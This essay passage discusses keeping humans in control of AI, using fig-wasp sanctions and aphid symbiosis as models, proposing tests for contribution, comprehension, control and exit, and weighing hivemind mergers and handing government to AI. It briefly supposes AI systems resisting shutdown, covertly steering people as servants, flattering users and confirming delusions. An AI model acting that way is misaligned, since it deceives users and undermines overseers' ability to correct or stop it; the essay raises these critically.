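People who can switch AI suppliers have similar leverage. A family with twenty years of notes in one company's assistant is like the fish with a single cleaning station, unless the law makes the company hand over the notes in a form competitors can use. The competitors also have to behave differently, because switching won't help if every assistant flatters its users because flattery sells.

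Sanctions work even when a host cannot choose its partner in advance. Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, compared wasps with and without pollen in six pairs of fig and wasp species. Where the wasps pollinate actively, fewer offspring survived if the mother had brought no pollen, often because the tree dropped the fig. There was no such penalty where the wasps carry pollen without effort and so have little to gain by cheating. Wasps without pollen were rarer in the species with heavier penalties.

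If cheating gains a partner c, and the partner has a chance d of losing L for it, honesty pays when

d × L > c

If a company could earn £10 million by having its medical AI favour expensive drugs, and had a one-in-five chance of being caught, it would need to face a penalty of more than £50 million to be deterred. The state must also be able to impose that penalty without seriously harming itself. A fig tree loses little by dropping one fig because it has many others. A government that gets 15 per cent of its revenue from one AI company, or a hospital with only one supplier, would hurt itself by cutting off the offender. Sanctions are much more believable when several suppliers each do a small, replaceable part of the work.

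The third safeguard is shared fate. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from their diet, and mothers pass the bacteria on to their young. A bacterium whose aphid starves leaves no descendants, so it benefits from keeping its host well fed. If helping costs one partner c and gives the other b, and a fraction f of that benefit comes back, helping pays when

f × b > c

Extra care might cost an AI tutoring company £20 a pupil and be worth £200 to each pupil. The company gains from it only if it receives more than a tenth of the £200. Hourly payment might give it nothing extra, while payment based on what pupils can do a year later could give it enough. But the company would then have a reason to improve whatever the contract measures, such as test scores, whether or not pupils learn more.

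These incentives act on companies, but it is much harder to give an AI system itself a shared fate with people. Solé and colleagues define agency by how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence, and today's AI systems have little of it. An owner can copy, pause or restart a system, and the system loses nothing when a user's life goes badly. A system built to survive only while its users thrived would have a stake in their lives, but it would also have a reason to resist shutdown and to influence how people judged whether they were thriving.

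The safeguards also conflict. Partner choice and sanctions require partners that can separate, while shared fate is strongest when they can't. The aphid's bacteria, for example, have lost most of their genes and can't live anywhere else. A person who merged completely with an AI system might come to share its fate, but could no longer leave or punish it. This is a good reason to prefer a looser partnership, with contracts and laws to connect the two sides' interests.

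### Why close coupling is powerful and fragile

Solé and colleagues call tightly integrated human–AI systems "both the most scalable and the most fragile form" of coupling. A person can supervise only so many simple tools, because they have to make every decision themselves. If person and machine share the decisions, they can take on more, but mistakes can spread as quickly as corrections.

A small difference in each exchange separates the two cases. If each exchange with a chatbot shrinks a false belief by a tenth, about 12 per cent of it remains after 20 exchanges. If each exchange strengthens it by a tenth, it ends up 6.7 times as strong. Twenty letters might take a year, which would give friends plenty of time to notice the change, but twenty messages to a chatbot might take an evening. Solé and colleagues offer a conceptual map and no experiment, so they can't say how often either case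 occurs. They point out that successful mergers in evolution needed ways to align the parts' interests and suppress conflict, and that nothing guarantees that people and AI will have them.

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that safety should come from the way a person and an AI regulate each other as one thinking system, instead of from outside control of the AI. The AI might have to justify its claims, state its uncertainty and use varied sources. People would remain responsible for goals, values and interpreting context, a shorter list of responsibilities than Licklider gave them.

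They also suggest measuring how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. A very small difference would be a useful warning sign, since someone who never departs from the AI's advice isn't correcting it. But a pair can't always detect its own failure. A lonely person whose chatbot confirms a delusion may feel that the partnership is going very well. Someone outside it, such as a friend, doctor or regulator, has to be able to see the problem and step in.

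### Conditions on the four tests

A partnership that met the following conditions would pass all four tests, even if the machines did most of the thinking:

| Test | Condition | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | People supply evidence or judgement that the AI lacks, or hold roles that the law reserves for them | Compare decisions made with and without them |
| Comprehension | People outside the supplying company can explain what each important system is for and what it has done | Ask them to explain it without AI help |
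| Control | People can correct, punish or stop a system at a cost they can bear | Shut off one supplier for a day |
| Exit | People can change systems or do without one, and keep their records, work and public services | Have volunteers try it |

Contribution is the least secure of these. As AI improves, people may have less evidence and judgement to add, and the partnership would depend more on the roles the law reserves for them. Those roles have value only if people already have enough control to protect them. It would therefore be safer to establish the controls while employers and governments still need human work, because people can use that work to bargain.

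Whether people can leave a partnership with machines depends partly on what everyone else does. A woman can delete her AI assistant, but she will still need one if her bank, her children's school and the tax office deal only with assistants. Governments could require essential services to serve people who don't have one, much as some require shops to accept cash.

A whole society also needs to be able to leave the partnership, and it has to practise doing so. In the clinic where the AI reads 90 per cent of X-rays correctly and the radiologist reads 70 per cent, she could work without the AI one day a month. She would read about 33 of every 1,000 X-rays alone and make about seven more mistakes than the AI would. The clinic could run the AI on the same X-rays that evening and correct most of these mistakes before any patient came to harm. It would then know what it could still do if the supplier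 failed or doubled its price.

All of this takes time and money, so a country that was alone in requiring it might lose business to others. It could reduce that disadvantage by applying the same conditions to every AI system sold within its borders, including foreign ones, as countries already do with food and aircraft. Foreign suppliers will often comply to keep access to a large market. A small country would probably need allies with the same rules, because a supplier could otherwise leave without losing much.

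## Would a subordinate place be bad for people?

Keeping control of AI systems takes time and money, so it matters what people would gain from it. Even if machines did the governing and most of the thinking, and kept everyone safe, healthy and comfortable, people could still lose four things: self-government; achievement and understanding; individuality; and, if they merged with the machines, perhaps their survival as the same persons. A population well cared for by an AI government might lose only the first and some of the second, while a happy member of a group mind might lose all four.

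### An offer Ruth can't take back

The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen (2020), in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, imagine visitors like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet into one collective, except that these visitors let each person choose whether to join. In a harder version of the story, nobody who joins can leave. Ruth, a 45-year-old geography teacher, may join a group mind of people and machines that is wiser than any single person and whose members are happier than people outside.

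The terms could vary. Ruth might keep her memories, or a vote on what the group mind does, and the visitors might agree to let her leave after all. How much each of these matters depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about this. Hedonists care only about how a life feels. Desire theorists care whether people get what they want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

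| If Ruth loses | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her memories | No loss if she feels as good without them | A loss if she wants to remember, or to finish what she began | A loss of knowledge, and of friendships that depend on a shared past |
| Her vote | No loss in itself | A loss if she wants a say | A loss of autonomy |
| Her exit | No loss in itself, but a risk | A loss if she wants to be able to leave | A loss of autonomy, even if she would have stayed |

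Many people would instinctively refuse the offer, perhaps partly because they prefer what they already have. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he expected most to refuse a life inside it. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine that they had always lived in such a machine and could now leave. In one version, close to half chose to stay. Ruth could likewise ask whether she would leave the group mind for a classroom if she had always been a member.

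Desire theorists face a further difficulty, because the group mind could satisfy Ruth either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants. If it changed what she wants, she might sincerely say a year later that she had never cared about voting. A desire theorist then has to decide whether the wishes she had before joining still count toward her well-being.

### Handing over the government

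Ruth could lose her say in how society is run without joining anything. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a view she often heard after moving to San Francisco, that the best realistic outcome is a "handover" in which a benevolent AI directs civilisation and people live comfortably under it. Someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told her he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

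The essayist Scott Alexander has argued for handing control to AI. In the passage that Teslo quotes, he says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that its aims were good, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Forethought, a research group, argues that if people do hand over control, they should choose AI systems that keep reflecting on ethics, because systems that merely obey might make this century's moral mistakes permanent.

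Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. That matters even to a hedonist, who sees no value in voting for its own sake. Suppose Ruth rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and life in the group mind at 9, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the group mind goes permanently wrong and her life drops to 2. Over 50 years she could expect about 31 good years and 19 bad ones, for a total of 318 points, against 350 if she stayed out. If she could leave when things went wrong and return to a life at 7, she could expect 412. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, she could expect 374 even without an exit, so a hedonist should join. The case for an exit based only on safety therefore weakens as people become more confident that the machine will stay benevolent.

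Philip Pettit has an argument that doesn't weaken in this way. He holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on his goodwill. On this view, Ruth loses something when she gives up her vote, even if the group mind never acts against her. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about governments in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei notes that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since ancient Greece. He doubts the promise, but thinks people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it were true, and he applies this to rule by AI. He treats letting AI drive a car or design a drug as a separate question, on which his view is mixed.

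In a lecture that OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, also rejects handover, even if people would benefit enormously. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he bases people's claim to stay in charge on their having built civilisation. The article objects that he never explains what is valuable about human rule. Having built something is a weak claim to run it forever, since parents don't govern their grown children. Democracies rely on a better reason, that everyone should have a say because everyone has to live with the results. They don't give clever people extra votes, and the same reason would still apply if machines were cleverer than everyone.

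Mowshowitz accepts that people don't want to hand over control, but replies that every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, people who value self-government have a reason to oppose building it, and would be unwise to count on keeping control once it is built.

Michael Hochberg takes a calmer, biological view. In the statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he observes that in many of life's great transitions the parts lost autonomy and the results were more complex and more stable. But unlike a mitochondrion, Ruth has wellbeing to lose. Stability also benefits the whole, and a stable system can harm its members for a very long time, as serfdom did. Hochberg's point is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a loss of autonomy must end in collapse, but it doesn't show whether Ruth would be better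 off.

### Servants who think they are customers

In 1993, Gregory Stock described humanity as the superorganism Metaman. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, Stock (2026) imagines a fairly dim AI planning to make people its minions. It would convince them that the whole thing was their idea and that the machines were serving them, then have them build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths, carry phones that record them and put AI in charge of their weapons. Stock jokes that people are already doing all this, often at the expense of their families and friends. According to the introduction to the extract, he doesn't believe in doomsday scenarios.

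By the same reasoning, farmers serve wheat, since they plough, water and weed for it. Most people find that idea funny rather than alarming because wheat has no plans. Stock's picture therefore describes servitude only if the AI has aims of its own and is steering people, even indirectly. Otherwise, people who build data centres are working for wages and for the companies that employ them.

A hedonist would not object to servitude if the servants were cheerful. A desire theorist would ask whether they would still choose this work if they understood the arrangement. Stock's minions would fail that test, because the plan depends on hiding the arrangement from them. The group mind in Ruth's case is more honest, since it tells her the terms before she joins.

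Stock also describes how such an AI could get rid of people without fighting them. It would help them for a hundred years, until it ran their transport, trade, factories and homes, and then switch itself off. By then people would depend on the AI too completely to give it up, and it could do them enormous harm just by shutting down.

### The case for joining

Danaher and Petersen think people should take the visitors' offer seriously. They distinguish two ways minds can unite. In rational unity, members share beliefs, aims and plans, as a close couple or a good team already does to some extent. In phenomenological unity, they share experiences, so that one person feels what another feels. Both come in degrees. Members of a loose hivemind still matter individually, while members of a strict one have dissolved into the whole. Danaher and Petersen mainly defend the strict kind because it is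 the harder case.

It begins with an argument for keeping an open mind:

1. If moral norms vary greatly between times and cultures, people should be open to the possibility that their own are mistaken.
2. Moral norms do vary greatly.
3. The Western emphasis on the individual is one of these norms.
4. People should therefore be open to alternatives, including the hivemind.

The argument is sound within its limits, but the paper's own examples of moral change fit it poorly. They include the rejection of slavery, colonialism and legal torture, and of the view that women should have fewer rights than men. Each of these changes protected individuals from someone who claimed the right to direct them, so if the history shows any trend, it is away from the hivemind. Danaher and Petersen would answer that individualism is fairly recent and far from universal. Early Greek societies put the family and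 the state first, and some Buddhist traditions deny that there is a lasting self.

Danaher and Petersen then give four reasons why a hivemind might be desirable. The first is intimacy, because a shared mind would let people share their thoughts fully, which even lovers can't do. Critics say that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that a loose hivemind would keep some separation, and that the ideal of intimacy sets no limit on how close people should become. But Ruth doesn't feel close to the left half of her own brain, because it isn't someone else. If she and her husband merged into one mind, neither would have the other's company, and if their daughter refused to join, they would both have left her.

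They also argue that a more unified society should solve more problems, because people survive by pooling knowledge and science needs ever larger teams. They are right that curing cancer matters much more than who cures it, but Ruth would benefit from the cure without joining. If AI systems can find it on their own, the argument supports using them but not merging with them.

The third reason is moral. People favour themselves partly because they believe they are deeply separate from everyone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that when he gave up this belief, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared" and he cared more about others. In a fully united mind, no member could be selfish at another's expense. But the group mind could still be selfish towards outsiders, as ant colonies are towards other colonies. Parfit also changed his outlook by thinking about the question, without help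 from technology.

Finally, Danaher and Petersen argue that a member's life could still have meaning. Most theories connect meaning with satisfying experiences, worthwhile results or both, and neither has to belong to a single human being. Nozick thought that people find meaning by connecting with something larger than themselves, which a hivemind would let them do literally. A hivemind might also outlive its members' bodies, as companies outlive their founders, but that doesn't settle whether Ruth would still be there to enjoy it. Danaher and Petersen conclude only that a hivemind is one desirable future among several and may not be the best.

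Two philosophers give reasons to think individuality is harder to give up. Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to fit their drives into a single plan, because a body can do only one thing at a time. Tim Christie argues that morality is built around the fact that humans are separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen point out that both accept that technology could change this. In a strict hivemind, Ruth's body would be something like a hand, and would no longer need its own plan.

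A rare natural case suggests that people can share experiences and still be distinct individuals. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and tastes, yet they have different personalities and sometimes quarrel. Members of a loose hivemind might also remain distinct people, but with less privacy. MacKellar, in *Cyborg Mind*, expects links between brains and computers to affect people's private mental life and even the idea that individuals have clear boundaries.

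### Is the group mind really wiser?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor would question the offer's assumption that the group mind is wiser than Ruth. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to calling AI "superhuman" for solving problems faster than people. She argues that AI systems have no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence, and that calling them superhuman implies these hardly matter. She thinks people who get used to the word will value their own agency and autonomy less, whether it makes them enthusiastic about AI or afraid of it.

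Vallor's argument is about what problem-solving leaves out, so the large improvement in AI problem-solving since 2024 doesn't affect it. A better reply is that a machine might give good moral advice without feeling anything, as a good book can. Vallor is also too sure when she writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. But if she is right about that, it affects the rest of the offer too, because a group mind that was mostly machine could report great happiness while most of it felt nothing.

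Her argument also bears on what Ruth would understand. Suppose the group mind knows more about rivers and climate than all geographers combined. If Ruth keeps a mind of her own inside it, she may, like the Sumerian scribe, contribute to something she can't follow. If she dissolves into it, the group mind will understand rivers superbly, but it is doubtful that Ruth will. An objective-list theorist who values understanding would count the first case as a loss to her, and could count the second as a gain to her only if she survives the merger.

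Outside the group mind, Ruth would at least still be able to achieve things that don't depend on being the best. People still enjoy getting better at chess, and she could enjoy working out why a river bends even if a machine knew the answer. But she might lose the sense that her pupils need her. Teslo finds hardly any satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another once machines did all the work.

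### Would it still be Ruth?

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who enhances their brain may no longer be the same person afterward. Suppose engineers gradually replace a woman's brain with chips until none of the original is left. If a person is a living brain, she died during the process, even though no single operation seemed to kill her and the result still answers to her name.

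Many people who hope to merge with AI believe instead that a person is a pattern of information, which could run on chips as well as on neurons. Schneider has argued that matching the pattern isn't enough. A computer could run Ruth's pattern while Ruth was still alive, and the two would then live different lives, so they can't both be her. Large enhancements would also change the pattern. Anyone who merges is risking their life on a theory of personal identity that philosophers haven't agreed on.

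Parfit answered that survival in this strict sense isn't what matters. He thought a person's existence over time consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, which can be stronger or weaker, and that there is no further fact about whether the later person is "really" the same. This fits ordinary experience, since Ruth shares few memories or plans with the child she was at five and doesn't mourn that child.

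But gradual change is not fully reassuring, even on Parfit's view. Suppose that each day after joining, Ruth loses 1 per cent of her remaining old memories and traits, and the group mind supplies new ones. Each day she is 99 per cent the same as the day before, so the chain is unbroken, but after a year only about 2.6 per cent of the old Ruth is left (0.99³⁶⁵). Parfit could say that very little of what mattered about her survival has survived, though she never noticed a break. Keeping her memories therefore matters most to whether Ruth survives the merger. Even a hedonist has to ask whether she does, because the happiness that follows is good for Ruth only if she is the one who feels it.

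### A new species, or a successor

Émile Torres extends the worry from one person to the human species. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres argues that people who uploaded their minds would no longer be *Homo sapiens*, so Altman's plan to avoid extinction by merging would itself be a form of extinction. Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the view that some kind of posthuman should replace humanity.

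Torres doesn't object to all technology. In The Nation, Torres accepts that people have been merging with their tools since the first stone scrapers, and welcomes pacemakers and cochlear implants. Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that would replace it with something else, such as uploaded minds that could copy memories and traits from one another until the boundaries between them blurred.

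However, if everyone on Earth freely became something else and lived well, it is hard to say who would have suffered from the loss of *Homo sapiens*. A biologist might classify Ruth as a new species after the merger, but she has more reason to care whether she is still Ruth. Torres's other objections don't depend on whether we count as a new species. Rich people might keep the option to themselves, and those who refused could find themselves powerless. A tyrant could also torture an uploaded Ruth indefinitely, because software doesn't age and she might not be able to escape by dying, as people in the worst prisons eventually do.

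Some people would accept human extinction if better minds took over. Teslo quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and The Nation reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, considers digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution. A serious argument for their view is that if what matters is how much knowledge, beauty and happiness the universe contains, and machines would produce more of all three, then replacing people with machines is an improvement. Supporters could also compare the machines to children, since parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive and surpass them.

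Parents expect to live out their own lives first, though, and few would agree to die early to make room for a more gifted child. Better minds also wouldn't have to replace people, since the universe has room for both. If Vallor is right that machines feel nothing, they would add no happiness, and if they replaced people, nobody would be left to enjoy the beauty. The view is most defensible if no one dies early, every existing person lives well, and later generations choose to have fewer children or none. Even then, people who value the continuation of human life for its own sake would lose something.

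### What Ruth can agree to

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should force people into a hivemind, so they have to show that people can consent to joining one. One objection compares joining to selling oneself into slavery, which most people think is unacceptable even if the person agrees to it. They answer that a slave is still a separate person who has lost her freedom, whereas a hivemind member who remains an individual could and should be free to withdraw. They compare a member who stops being an individual to someone who chooses assisted death for something she values more, though parts of the member live on in the hivemind.

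This answer rules out the version of the offer in which Ruth keeps her memories and her sense of herself but can never leave. Even if that life were pleasant, it would be close to the slavery they condemn. The answer permits the version in which she dissolves, but only by treating it as something like her death, which she might reasonably refuse at 45 and consider at 95. Danaher and Petersen advise people to try milder forms of union before taking any irreversible step.

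A real merger would probably happen in stages rather than through a single offer. They think people are already drifting towards hiveminds by sharing photographs and messages, and expect better devices to continue the drift in small steps that people welcome. If Ruth consented to a device that sends silent messages to her husband, she wouldn't be consenting to what she might become ten devices later. She would need to be able to stop at each step, and to judge the next device without the last one having already influenced her judgment.

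Ruth also cannot consent for anyone else. If she joins the group mind, she gives up her own way out. If a country permanently handed its government to an AI after a referendum, it would also take away the way out for people who voted against it and for everyone born afterwards.
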